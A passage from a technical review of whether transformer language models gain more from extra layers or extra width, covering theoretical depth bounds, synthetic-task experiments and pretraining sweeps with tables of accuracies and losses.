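The same argument applies inside a layer. Google's T5-11B has vectors of about 1,000 numbers between layers, but its attention heads have 16,000 dimensions in total. Wies and colleagues trained small models with the same ratio and estimate that a conventional shape could match T5-11B with about 55% of the parameters. A control that keeps d fixed and uses its spare parameters for more heads would therefore be weak.

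### When the required depth grows with the input

Some problems seem to need more layers as the input gets longer, including some regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. In a hard example known as A5, each of 60 symbols stands for one way to reorder five objects, and the model must report the order that results from all the reorderings so far.

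Combining n reorderings one at a time takes n steps. It is faster to merge neighboring pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 reorderings. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can recognize any regular language this way. Their main construction, a looped transformer, runs the same block of 8 layers about log₂ n times and then 9 final layers. Without reusing layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. The proof assumes idealized attention, in which a head divides its weight evenly among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

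They prove a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Each round doubles the length of the paths the model can detect. For example, a path of up to eight links connects i to j if some point k is within four links of both. For n points, this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers and n³ blank tokens as working space, so 128 points require 32 layers and about 2.1 million blank tokens. Some heads must also look at later tokens, which a decoder can't do.

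Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when some of their gates take a majority vote. Under standard conjectures, A5 and graph connectivity lie outside TC⁰, so a fixed-depth transformer would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve them. The width requirement is still unproven. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists as known only that TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, the class to which A5 belongs, and not that the two differ.

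A transformer that writes only about log n tokens of reasoning before answering also stays inside TC⁰, so on these problems log n extra rounds of layers help more than log n written steps. A number of written steps proportional to n is enough for every regular language, according to Yuan and colleagues. For A5 with 1,024 tokens, that is on the order of a thousand written steps, compared with ten passes through a block of layers.

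Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers on 100 million A5 sequences and recorded the longest position at which a model reached 95% accuracy, taking the best of several seeds. With d = 512, the depth needed for length n followed L = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8. With 6 layers, the length n that a model of width d could handle followed n = 7.2·log₂ d − 41.7. These two fits let us work out a matched comparison that they did not run.

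| Model | Layer parameters, relative to the first row | Length handled, by the fits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, d = 512 | 1 | 55 |
| 6 layers, d = 512 | 0.5 | 23 |
| 6 layers, d = 724 (matched control) | 1 | 27 |
| 6 layers, d ≈ 11,500 | about 250 | 55 |

On this task, nearly all of the deep model's gain would survive a width-matched control. However, the last row extrapolates the width fit far beyond the widest trained model (d = 1,024), and the fit rests on only four widths. The cap that Wies and colleagues describe may also partly explain why width helped so little, because A5 has a vocabulary of 60 symbols and the narrowest model had d = 128.

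*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that deeper transformers can recognize more, without relying on any conjecture. The task is to recognize strings with an exact number of alternating blocks, such as aaabbaab, which has four. A transformer with k layers can recognize k + 2 blocks but not k + 3, whatever its width, as long as the strings can be arbitrarily long and the model rounds its numbers to a fixed precision (except inside the attention sums). The paper first proves this for transformers without position information, then extends the result to common position encodings. Trained models came close to the prediction. Those with 6 layers scored 100% on seven blocks, 95% on eight, 66% on nine and 49% on ten.

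Adding blank tokens as extra parallel workspace doesn't remove the need for depth either. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, among low-precision models with polynomially many blank tokens, for any given depth there is a greater depth at which models can solve more problems. The theorem doesn't establish how much greater that depth must be.

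### Chains of facts

Questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" require the model to look up one fact, then use the answer to look up another. A k-hop task has k such links. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, prove a lower bound for transformers that answer directly, without writing intermediate steps:

L ≥ k / (8·p·d·H),

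where p is the precision in bits and H the number of heads per layer.

The argument again divides the input between Alice and Bob. The relations ("teacher", "instructor") come before the name in the question, so Alice can hold the relations and Bob the name. All information about the relations reaches the last few tokens through 4·L·H attention outputs, each made of d numbers of p bits, for a total of 4·L·H·d·p bits. This must be enough to distinguish every function that a chain of k relations can produce. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains of length k produce at least 1.5^k different functions, so 4·L·H·d·p must be at least k·log₂(1.5).

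The proof assumes that where the heads attend does not depend on the name in the question. Yao and colleagues find this reasonable because they see no obvious way for name-dependent attention to help, but they don't know whether the theorem holds without it. The theorem also holds only for some sets of relations. If every relation returned the person it started from, a chain of any length would be trivial.

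Width can freely replace depth in this bound. If each head has 64 dimensions, H is d/64, so L·d·H is proportional to L·d², as is the parameter count. A deep model and a control widened in the usual way to match its layer parameters therefore get the same bound. Only the control that enlarges d_ff is at a disadvantage, because its L·d·H is half as large.

The experiment accompanying the theorem varied depth at constant width, with 250 people, 10 relations and an amount of training data that had been enough for a 12-layer model. It gave these test accuracies, in percent.

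| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3-hop | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4-hop | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Longer chains needed more layers. Yao and colleagues did not train a widened control, so the shallow models were also smaller. Storage was probably not the problem, however, because the task contains about 2,500 facts, and even two layers have some 14 million weights if d was 768, as in their 12-layer model. The bound can't explain the table, because at d = 768 with 12 heads and 16 bits, it requires a second layer only when chains exceed about 1.2 million hops.

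Assuming a conjecture about parallel computation, Sanford and colleagues proved that the depth needed for a k-hop version of the induction task grows with log k.

Adding layers also does not remove a model's need to store facts, whether in its weights or its embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs subjects and answers at random. They prove a lower bound on the bits in the attention and feed-forward weights of any model that answers k-hop questions directly. The bound falls as the embedding of a single token gets larger, but it does not depend on the number of layers.

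They also give two constructions with k layers, which show roughly what each kind of storage costs:

- Narrow embeddings, with d growing only like k + log N + log R, need a feed-forward network with about N·R units in each layer, which serves as a lookup table.
- Wide embeddings can hold every answer reachable from a subject in advance, but then d grows like R^k · log N. With 16 relations and four hops, R^k is 65,536.

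If the model may write out each intermediate answer, one layer is enough for any number of hops, with d growing like R·log N + k. After writing a name, the model reads that name's embedding, so each step is a one-hop question. The theorem does not require k layers. That depth comes from the constructions, and a shallower construction might exist.

The lower bound is loose at realistic sizes. With a million subjects, 16 relations, two hops, d = 768 and 16-bit numbers, its right-hand side is negative, so it rules nothing out. The training runs are more useful for matched comparisons. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, single-layer models with trainable embeddings memorized everything at d = 128, while those with frozen random embeddings needed d = 512. Since embeddings can store facts, matching parameters without counting them may favor the wider model on tests of factual knowledge.

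### Applying the bounds to 6 and 12 layers

The theorems mostly describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a designer has to choose between two particular models. The following results come from applying the formulas to the 12-layer model, with 12 heads per layer, and its widened control, with 17, using 16-bit numbers.

| Result | 12 layers, d = 768 | 6 layers, d = 1,088 |
|---|---|---|
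| log₃ of separation rank (Levine and colleagues) | at least 1,681 | at most 2,322 |
| A5 length that the construction covers (Merrill and Sabharwal) | 2 | 1 |
| Longest chain that the bound allows (Yao and colleagues) | 14.2 million hops | 14.2 million hops |
| Alternating blocks at any string length (Yang and colleagues) | 14 | 8 |

Only the last row separates the models. The ranges for separation rank overlap, so the deep model's rank could be higher or lower than the control's. The A5 construction is so wasteful at this scale that trained models beat it easily, since the fit above has a 12-layer model handling 55 tokens. Even a 32-layer model gets a guarantee only up to length 64. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107, which leaves out the rounding up of log₂ n.)

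A single hard case is also enough to prove a lower bound of this kind. Yao and colleagues chose the two relations in their proof to make chains hard to compress, and Ravfogel and colleagues use random facts because they cannot be compressed. Real facts have regularities; for example, someone born in Lyon probably speaks French. Many regular languages are easy too. A single layer can check whether a string of any length contains a particular letter. Text may contain few problems like A5, and if so, a proof that A5 requires depth is weak evidence about the average loss on web pages.

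Finally, training may not find the weights that compute a function, even when such weights exist. In the larger dataset of Yao and colleagues, with 500 people and 20 relations, a 12-layer model trained on one million 4-hop questions answered 6.3% of new ones correctly. With two million, it answered all of them correctly. Only 100,000 4-hop questions were enough when training began with 2-hop questions and added longer chains in stages. The depth, width and parameter count were the same in all three cases.

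## Controlled experiments on reasoning and compositional tasks

Most of the bounds above are too loose to predict whether a 12-layer model should beat a 6-layer model of the same size, so answering that question requires training both. Synthetic tasks are a good place to start because the experimenter can set how many steps each answer takes, then change depth and width separately to see which one affects accuracy.

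### Following a chain of letters

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, trained small decoders on a k-hop version of the induction task. One hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter and reads the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The second hop starts from that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

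Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that follows a chain of k lookups in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, although the task seems to need about k. The first two layers find the position one hop back for every letter in the string at once. In the third layer, each position attends to the position one hop back and copies the one-hop result already found there, which gives the position two hops back. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop results to reach four hops, and six layers are enough for 16.

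The models had 2 to 6 layers, d = 128 and 4 attention heads per layer. Each was trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new strings per step. Each 100-token string used a four-letter alphabet and began with a token giving the number of hops, k, from 0 to 16. The number of hops a model could handle roughly doubled with each added layer. The 2-layer model learned ordinary induction but got at least 10% of the answers wrong on every longer chain. The 3-layer model's error stayed below 1% for one and two hops, then rose quickly. The 4-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the 5-layer model up to 8, and the 6-layer model up to 16.

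The models also seem to have learned something like the doubling construction. Sanford and colleagues compared where the attention heads pointed with the positions 1, 2, 3 or more hops back. In the 6-layer model, on one test string, the best-matching heads in layers 2 to 6 pointed back 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, while exact doubling would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A 4-layer model got 61% of its answers wrong on 16-hop chains, and none of its later heads matched any number of hops well.

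They then trained the same five depths with d = 256 and 8 heads. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer but required far more parameters. The chain lengths for the wider models follow from this rough equivalence. The parameter counts below include embeddings.

| Model | Parameters | Longest chain with a small error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, d = 128 | 0.61 million | 2 hops |
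| 2 layers, d = 256 | 1.61 million | about 2 hops |
| 6 layers, d = 128 | 1.21 million | 16 hops |
| 5 layers, d = 256 | 3.98 million | about 16 hops |

An extra layer at d = 128 adds 0.2 million weights. Doubling the width adds 1.2 million to the 2-layer model and 3.0 million to the 5-layer model, which is 6 to 15 times as many for about the same gain.

Sanford and colleagues did not match parameter counts, but the second and third rows come close. The 2-layer model has a third more parameters than the 6-layer one, yet follows chains about an eighth as long. If each doubling of width replaced one layer, a 3-layer model would need d = 1,024 to equal the 6-layer model, and its layers together would hold 32 times as many parameters. That width is well beyond the two they tried.

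The setup may have both helped and hurt the shallow models. The narrower models' 128 dimensions exceed the 100 tokens of a string, and with only four letters, a letter's previous occurrence is usually close by. Sanford and colleagues think both features help shallow models, so longer strings or larger alphabets might widen the gap. But the vocabulary had only 30 entries, and the cap that Wies and colleagues describe could have kept the wider models from using their full width.

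Depth helps less on some chains. Yao and colleagues studied chains of memorized facts and found that the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of hops k, while the training data needed grows exponentially. Models probably can't use doubling there. Doubling works on strings because every hop is the same operation, so a position can reuse another position's result. In "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer", each hop uses a different relation, and merging two hops in advance would mean working out the combined relation for every person.

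### 100,000 parameters in five shapes

Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, did match the parameter count. They compared five models with about 100,000 parameters each: 1 layer of width 125, 2 of width 89, 4 of width 63, 8 of width 45 and 10 of width 40. L·d², the number of layers times the width squared, is nearly the same in all five. Each layer has about 6d² weights, half the usual 12d², so the feed-forward width was probably close to d.

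The inputs were graphs of 50 or 100 points, with 5,000 graphs in each dataset. One task was to decide whether the graph is connected, and the other two were to count its triangles and its 4-cycles, which are closed loops through four points. Yehudai and colleagues trained every shape for 100 epochs, tuned the learning rate and batch size over two values each, and averaged the results over three seeds.

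Training loss and test performance were about the same for all five shapes on all three tasks, but the shallow, wide models trained and ran much faster. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the speed difference to the fact that layers have to run in order.

Extra layers were therefore an efficient use of parameters on letter chains but didn't help on these graphs. The input format probably explains much of the difference. A token in the letter task holds one letter, so the model has to find each link by attention, and it can't look for the second link until it has found the first. In the graph tasks, each token represents one point and includes that point's complete list of links as a row of zeros and ones, so a single attention step can combine the link lists of several points.

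Yehudai and colleagues prove that two attention layers can tell one large cycle from two smaller ones if the width grows in proportion to the number of points. Their construction collects every link into one vector and leaves the remaining sequential work to the feed-forward network. The proof allows this network to compute any function and does not count its size as width.

The graph tasks also need few steps. A triangle has three edges however large the graph is. Checking connectivity can involve long paths, but random graphs dense enough to be connected usually have short ones. In a random graph of 100 nodes with about five edges each, a typical pair of nodes is about three steps apart. Some of the disconnected graphs also came from settings that produce fewer edges, so a model could partly solve the task by counting edges. Yehudai and colleagues mixed four kinds of random graph to weaken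 this cue, though the mixture may not remove it.

In one-layer models, the width needed to fit the counting tasks rose roughly in proportion to graph size as graphs grew from 50 to 400 points. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so a graph eight times as large takes about 64 times as many weights in the layer. Assuming the same conjecture as the k-hop bound, Yehudai and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of path fragments forms a cycle that uses every link exactly once takes a width of almost n² for n points, unless depth grows at least like log n. They did not train deeper models on the larger graphs, so the experiments don't show the size at which depth would start to help. They also used encoder layers, in which every token can attend to every other, so the tie may not carry over to decoders.

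### Arithmetic problems with written steps

In both of these tasks the model answers directly. A model that writes out its intermediate steps might need less depth, since each written step gives it another full pass through its layers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested depth in that setting, using GPT-2-style decoders trained only on synthetic word problems.

Each problem states, in shuffled order, how several quantities depend on one another and asks for the value of one of them. For example, one quantity may equal 12 more than the sum of two others. Arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the calculations easy, so 17 + 13 = 7. The training solutions compute only the quantities that the answer depends on, one operation at a time. In the harder of two datasets, training problems took up to 21 operations and test problems up to 32. A program checked every step of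 the model's solution as well as the final answer.

Ye and colleagues compared five depths at each of two sizes, with width always 64 times the number of heads. The table shows layer parameters, calculated as 12·L·d², and mean accuracy over 26 test sets, in percent.

| Layers | Smaller size: d | Layer parameters | Accuracy | Larger size: d | Layer parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
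| 4 | 1,344 | 86.7 million | 72.2 | 1,920 | 176.9 million | 68.6 |
| 8 | 960 | 88.5 million | 90.3 | 1,344 | 173.4 million | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 84.9 million | 91.9 | 1,088 | 170.5 million | 92.1 |
| 16 | 640 | 78.6 million | 92.5 | 960 | 176.9 million | 95.0 |
| 20 | 576 | 79.6 million | 94.0 | 832 | 166.1 million | 94.7 |

The 20-layer model with d = 576 beat the 4-layer model with d = 1,920 by 25 points, despite having less than half the layer parameters. (The paper's introduction says the deep model has 16 layers and d = 576, apparently by mistake, since the list of trained shapes includes no such model.) Most of the gain came between 4 and 8 layers, and going from 8 to 20 layers added only 3 to 4 points. Parameter count explains almost none of the gain, since the deepest model at each size has fewer layer parameters than the shallowest.

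Average accuracy on the training mix, which contains many short problems, understates how much worse the 4-layer model does on long ones. On the harder dataset with the question placed last, the larger 4-layer model solved 97.0% of problems drawn from that mix, and the 20-layer model with d = 576 solved 100%. At exactly 21 operations, the 4-layer model solved 71.7% and the 20-layer model 99.8%. At 32 operations, they solved 27.3% and 87.4%, respectively.

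Written steps did not remove the need for depth, and Ye and colleagues think the reason is planning. Before writing the first step, the model has to work out which quantities matter, and the training solutions don't spell this out. To look for such planning, they froze a trained model, appended the name of a quantity to the problem, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to predict whether the answer depends on that quantity. In a 20-layer model, the classifier was accurate at early layers for quantities one step from the question, but only at later layers for quantities further away, up to eight steps. This fits a search that moves outward layer by layer, but the evidence is correlational, and they add that a single layer might carry out more than one step. They also expect shallower models to be enough if the training solutions wrote out the planning.

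The training recipe weakens the comparison a little, but far too little to explain a 20-point gap. Every shape used the same peak learning rate, 0.002. This is fair within each size, because the rule that McLeish and colleagues use gives nearly the same rate to models of equal size. But that rule would give the larger models a rate about 30% lower, and too high a rate might be why the 4-layer model got worse when its parameters doubled. Each reported accuracy is also the best of four results, from two seeds and two ways of generating text. Picking the best inflates the scores of unstable models, so differences of a point or two among the deeper models mean little.

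Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects to the whole design of Ye and colleagues' study. Davis argues that the problems are ungrammatical nonsense built from a single sentence template, that arithmetic modulo 23 cuts the numbers off from any real situation, and that a transformer trained only on such problems is not a language model. Davis also thinks the depth finding has no importance for real systems, since Ye and colleagues concede that t steps of reasoning don't require t layers.

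Davis is right that these accuracies are weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles a school math problem. The comparison between model shapes is still valid, because all ten models were given the same odd problems. Davis grants that the study would be acceptable as one of abstract equations. Abstract equations are enough for the question of depth. In the conference version of the paper, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that their conclusions hold when the arithmetic is modulo 2,003. Ye and colleagues suspect, however, that mathematical reasoning makes up so little of web text that an advantage of depth would barely show in perplexity.

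### Pretrained models and new combinations

Petty and colleagues trained their models on web text before training them on the test tasks, which makes the models more like ordinary language models. They built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters per model, including embeddings and output head. Depth ranges from 1 to 7 layers in the smallest family and from 1 to 32 in the other two. Within a family, d is constant and d_ff shrinks as layers are added, following the formula given earlier. The totals are consistent with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. If that is right, embeddings and head account for about 33 of the 41 million parameters in the smallest family, and the layers have only about 8 million.

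Every model read about 131 billion tokens of web text: one million steps of 128 sequences with 1,024 tokens each. Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned each one for 10,000 steps on four tasks that test compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts:

- COGS asks for the logical form of an English sentence. The test sentences use familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it had only appeared as a subject, or familiar structures in new arrangements.
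- COGS-vf uses the same sentences with a simpler output format that has no numbered variables.
- GeoQuery turns questions about US geography into database queries.
- English passivization turns active sentences into passive ones.

An answer counts as correct only if the whole output is exactly right. The main results average five runs, but the table below shows a single run of each model in the 134-million-parameter family (d = 768). Lower perplexity is better, and the other scores are percentages.

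| Layers | d_ff | Perplexity | COGS | COGS-vf | GeoQuery | Passivization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 36,000 | 33.6 | 19.4 | 26.3 | 72.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | about 17,000 | 22.3 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 8,193 | 19.4 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 78.2 | 59.3 |
| 6 | 5,121 | 18.7 | 74.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 49.4 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 18.1 | 73.0 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| 21 | 731 | 18.3 | 75.1 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 |
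| 32 | 128 | 19.2 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 94.8 |

Perplexity was lowest at 5 layers in the smallest family, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest. One-layer models had perplexities 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times that of the best model of the same size. Adding a second layer brought by far the biggest improvement, which fits the idea that a second layer makes induction heads possible, although Petty and colleagues did not look for them.

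After that the curve flattens quickly. In the middle family, every model tested from 8 to 21 layers had a perplexity within about 1% of the best. The rows for 6 and 12 layers are a matched comparison like the running example, with the shallow model's d_ff enlarged. The deeper model's perplexity is 3% lower, a difference in loss of about 0.033 nats. By the Kaplan power law, doubling a model's parameters at this loss would lower the loss by about 0.15 nats. Six extra layers at a fixed size thus helped roughly a fifth as much as doubling the parameters would.

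The best depth also depends on the rule for matching parameter counts. At 32 layers the middle family has d_ff = 128, so the feed-forward network compresses each vector into far fewer than d dimensions. Petty and colleagues found that the matrices of their deepest models used fewer and fewer of their dimensions. If they had narrowed d instead, the optimum might have been deeper. Levine and colleagues did trade depth against d, and their fit projects an optimum of about 23 layers at the same layer parameter count.

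Deeper models generally did better on the test tasks, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. In all three families, accuracy leveled off at 4 to 6 layers on COGS and at 2 to 4 on COGS-vf and GeoQuery. Passivization accuracy kept improving with depth in the smaller families but was erratic in the largest, where single runs with 4, 6 and 8 layers scored 89.8%, 18.8% and 84.3%. The drop at 6 layers is more likely to be chance than an effect of depth.

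Petty and colleagues split COGS and COGS-vf into questions that put words in new roles and questions with new sentence structures, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than in training. Adding layers helped with new roles but made no meaningful difference on new structures, which even the largest deep models systematically got wrong. Performance on these two tasks may therefore have leveled off only because the models had already solved the easier questions. Nested clauses are also where extra sequential steps seem most likely to help, so this result is evidence against the simple view that adding layers improves composition.

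### Checkpoints with equal loss

The deeper models also had lower perplexity, and models that predict text better may do better on any later task. To control for this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each deeper model from the checkpoint whose perplexity matched the final perplexity of a shallower reference model, and repeated this with increasingly deep reference models. In the 134-million-parameter family on COGS, the deeper models still generalized better, up to about six layers.

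Deeper models fit the fine-tuning data better, which could by itself explain their higher scores on new combinations. As a second control, Petty and colleagues compared models at the point in fine-tuning when each had reached a loss of 0.0002 on familiar COGS examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.98% for the correct token. The deeper models still did better on the new combinations.

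The two controls show that neither better next-token prediction nor a better fit to the familiar examples fully explains the deeper models' lead on COGS. But each result comes from a single run per condition on one dataset, and neither control isolates the effect of depth.

Two models with equal perplexity can have different abilities, since they can reach the same average by being good at different tokens. The deeper model's checkpoint has seen less text, which would normally put it at a disadvantage and make its win more convincing. But a less trained model may adapt more easily to a new task, in which case the control would favor the deep model. Fine-tuning the same model from several of its checkpoints would show how much the choice of checkpoint matters. The second control has the same problem, because models reach a loss of 0.0002 after different numbers of steps.

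If extra layers help a model learn language, and knowing language helps it generalize, then part of depth's benefit comes from lower perplexity. Matching models on perplexity removes that part, however many runs are used. This is useful for explaining the effect, but someone choosing between a deep and a shallow model wants to know the total benefit, which the ordinary comparison at equal parameter count already measures.

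The 12-layer model has twice the attention weights of the 6-layer one at every checkpoint, so its win could come from the extra attention. A control with a larger d would help rule that out.

### The case for shallower models

Petty and colleagues conclude from the flat curves that, for a given parameter budget, transformers can be shallower than usual with little loss in performance. Their argument relies on the time per training step, which grew linearly with depth among the models with 374 million parameters.

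Extra computation explains very little of that growth. With d = 1,024 and a context of 1,024 tokens, each layer adds about 2 million operations per token under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, on top of roughly 750 million that depend only on parameter count. Going from 1 layer to 32 increases computation by about 9%. The rest of the growth comes from running the layers one after another.

They recommend shallower models in two situations. With a fixed amount of data, a shallow model finishes training much sooner and ends up close to the best perplexity. With a fixed number of GPU hours, it can train on more text, which may make it better than the deep model. A shallow model also generates text faster after training, since each token passes through fewer layers.

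The first recommendation follows from their measurements if perplexity is what matters. It is less safe for tasks like the long arithmetic problems of Ye and colleagues, or passivization, where the 6-layer model in the table scored 49% and the 12-layer model 87%. The second is a prediction, because Petty and colleagues trained every model on the same 131 billion tokens and did not use the hours a shallow model would save to train it longer. The GPU-hour results of McLeish and colleagues are consistent with this prediction, but may not carry over to other setups.

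## Pretraining sweeps over model shape

The largest models that Petty and colleagues trained had 374 million parameters, and most language models in use are larger. To find out how shape affects larger models, researchers run sweeps in which they train models of different shapes but nearly equal size on the same text and compare the losses.

### A weak effect in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues ran the best-known early sweep. They varied the number of layers and d together to keep 12·L·d² constant, and used their fitted power law to correct for the small size differences that remained. Their billion-parameter models ranged from 6 layers with d = 4,288 to 207 layers with d = 768. The 6-layer model reached a loss within 3% of a 48-layer model with d = 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. They concluded that performance depends strongly on size and only very weakly on shape.

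But a 3% difference in loss is not negligible. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, a model needs 1.48 times as many parameters to lower its loss by 3%, so going from 48 layers to 6 could raise the loss as much as removing a third of the weights. The law predicts a loss of about 2.3 nats at this size, so the gap is up to 0.07 nats. They also estimate run-to-run variation at about 0.05 nats, so single runs could not have resolved most of the differences at issue in later studies.

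Their learning-rate rule depended only on parameter count, so a 6-layer and a 207-layer model with the same number of parameters trained at the same rate. They suspected that the rule should also depend on width. They tested models of several shapes, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, on other kinds of text, including Wikipedia and books, and found no effect of depth beyond what the loss on the training distribution predicted.

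### Fine-tuning changes the ranking

A year later at Google, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained more than 200 configurations of T5, the company's encoder-decoder model, with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 17 language-understanding tasks. In *Scale Efficiently*, they report that pretraining loss closely followed model size regardless of model shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but that scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language tasks, mostly did not.

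The table pairs standard T5 sizes with the deeper alternatives that Tay and colleagues recommend. Layer counts combine the encoder and decoder, parameter counts include embeddings, and the score is an average over three benchmark collections.

| Model | Layers | d | Parameters | Pretraining loss | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 + 12 | 768 | 223 million | 1.752 | 79.16 |
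| Deepened Small | 24 + 24 | 512 | 193 million | 1.783 | 79.92 |
| Large | 24 + 24 | 1,024 | 738 million | 1.605 | 82.87 |
| Deepened Base | 36 + 36 | 768 | 621 million | 1.626 | 82.89 |
| XL | 24 + 24 | 1,024 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.38 |
| Deepened Large | 36 + 36 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.27 |

In each pair, the deeper model had a higher pretraining loss and an equal or better score. The deeper models are also smaller, so their higher loss is expected, and extra size can't explain their scores. In a more extreme comparison, a 12-layer model with the very large feed-forward network of T5's 11-billion-parameter version had a lower pretraining loss than a 32-layer model but scored worse on SuperGLUE (76.5 against 79.9).

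The baselines partly explain the deeper models' lead. T5-XL has the same d as T5-Large and gets most of its extra size from a feed-forward width of 16,384, which is 16 times d. A model with 36 ordinary layers beats it, which shows that an oversized feed-forward network is a poor use of parameters. Petty and colleagues also found this at the other extreme of their d_ff formula. The 11-billion-parameter T5 also has the attention bottleneck that Wies and colleagues identified. The first pair is the fairest comparison because both models have d_ff = 4d. The deeper model leads by 0.8 points there, based on one reported result per model.

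The same deepened Small model tied Base on four of 12 further tasks and beat it on seven, mostly by less than one point. Tay and colleagues advise adding layers before anything else, and report that the benefit levels off at 32 to 36 layers. They say in their abstract that this approach saves 50% of the parameters, but the model behind that figure has 134 million to Base's 223 million, a saving of 40%, and scores 0.4 points lower on average.

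### Matched decoders from 50 million to 2 billion parameters

The Gemstones suite from McLeish and colleagues consists of decoders and matches their sizes more carefully. Its 22 models fall into five size groups, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with depths of 3 to 80 layers and widths of 256 to 3,072. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens. The larger groups have three shapes each: one close to existing models, one wide and one deep.

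Deeper models reached a given loss with fewer operations, and wider models reached it in fewer GPU hours. Beyond some depth, though, making models deeper no longer saved operations either. The narrowest, deepest models needed up to about 50% more operations than the most efficient shape to reach the same loss, and more than 200% more GPU hours.

The cleanest test of depth in the suite compares three models with about 1 billion parameters each: 8 layers with d = 2,560, 18 layers with d = 1,792 and 36 layers with d = 1,280. McLeish and colleagues plotted average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks at four points between 200 and 350 billion tokens. Accuracy rose with depth, and the trend was similar for the models of about 500 million and 2 billion parameters.

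Some of the deeper models' lead may come from having more parameters in their layers. Models in each group are matched on total parameters, which include separate embedding and output matrices, and these matrices take a larger share of a wider model. Each layer holds about 15d² weights, so the layers of the three models hold roughly 786, 867 and 885 million, from shallowest to deepest. By the Kaplan power law, the deepest model's 12% advantage over the shallowest would lower loss by about 0.9%, or some 0.02 nats. The accuracies are reported only in a chart, so it is hard to say how much of the lead this explains. On MMLU, one of the eight benchmarks, the larger models scored between 28% and 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

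The shallowest model, with 8 layers, also had trouble in training. Some of the widest models developed loss spikes after 50 billion tokens, so McLeish and colleagues reran them with more cautious settings, which treat a very wide model as if its depth were d/100. For the 8-layer model, that means 26 layers and a learning rate about 45% lower. With these settings the models trained to 350 billion tokens, but most of them diverged when training continued. The 8-layer model may therefore have lost partly because nobody yet knew how to train that shape well.

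McLeish and colleagues did more tuning than most. They set their learning-rate rule with short sweeps on four extreme shapes, then repeated runs for 100 billion tokens at half the rate, which gave slightly higher losses. They do not mention repeating runs with different seeds.

Li and colleagues' Bilibili comparison of 36-layer and 9-layer models agrees with the trio, and it avoids the embedding problem by excluding embedding weights when matching parameter counts. It measures the average score on six benchmarks rather than loss, and again gives the result only as a chart without numbers. The same report suggests that learning-rate tuning matters. Raising the peak rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave what they call a stable and significant advantage, but they do not mention tuning the rate separately for the deep and shallow models.

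### Testing *The Depth Delusion* against its own tables

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that current language models are several times too deep and should be wider instead. Training passes an error signal, the gradient, backward from the output through every layer. In their account, this signal fades on the way, so the early layers of a deep, narrow model learn slowly and their parameters are wasted.

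The sweep covered 30 decoders, 18 with 27 to 609 million parameters and 12 with about 1, 3 or 7 billion. These are the results for the 12 larger models, with embeddings included in the parameter counts.

| Size | Layers | d | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12 | 2,560 | 1.21 billion | 2.847 |
| 1B | 24 | 1,792 | 1.11 billion | **2.821** |
| 1B | 48 | 1,280 | 1.08 billion | 2.839 |
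| 1B | 64 | 1,152 | 1.14 billion | 2.897 |
| 1B | 80 | 1,024 | 1.11 billion | 2.978 |
| 3B | 16 | 3,840 | 3.23 billion | 2.553 |
| 3B | 24 | 3,072 | 3.03 billion | 2.534 |
| 3B | 40 | 2,432 | 3.09 billion | **2.519** |
| 3B | 56 | 2,176 | 3.03 billion | 2.585 |
| 3B | 72 | 1,792 | 2.96 billion | 2.681 |
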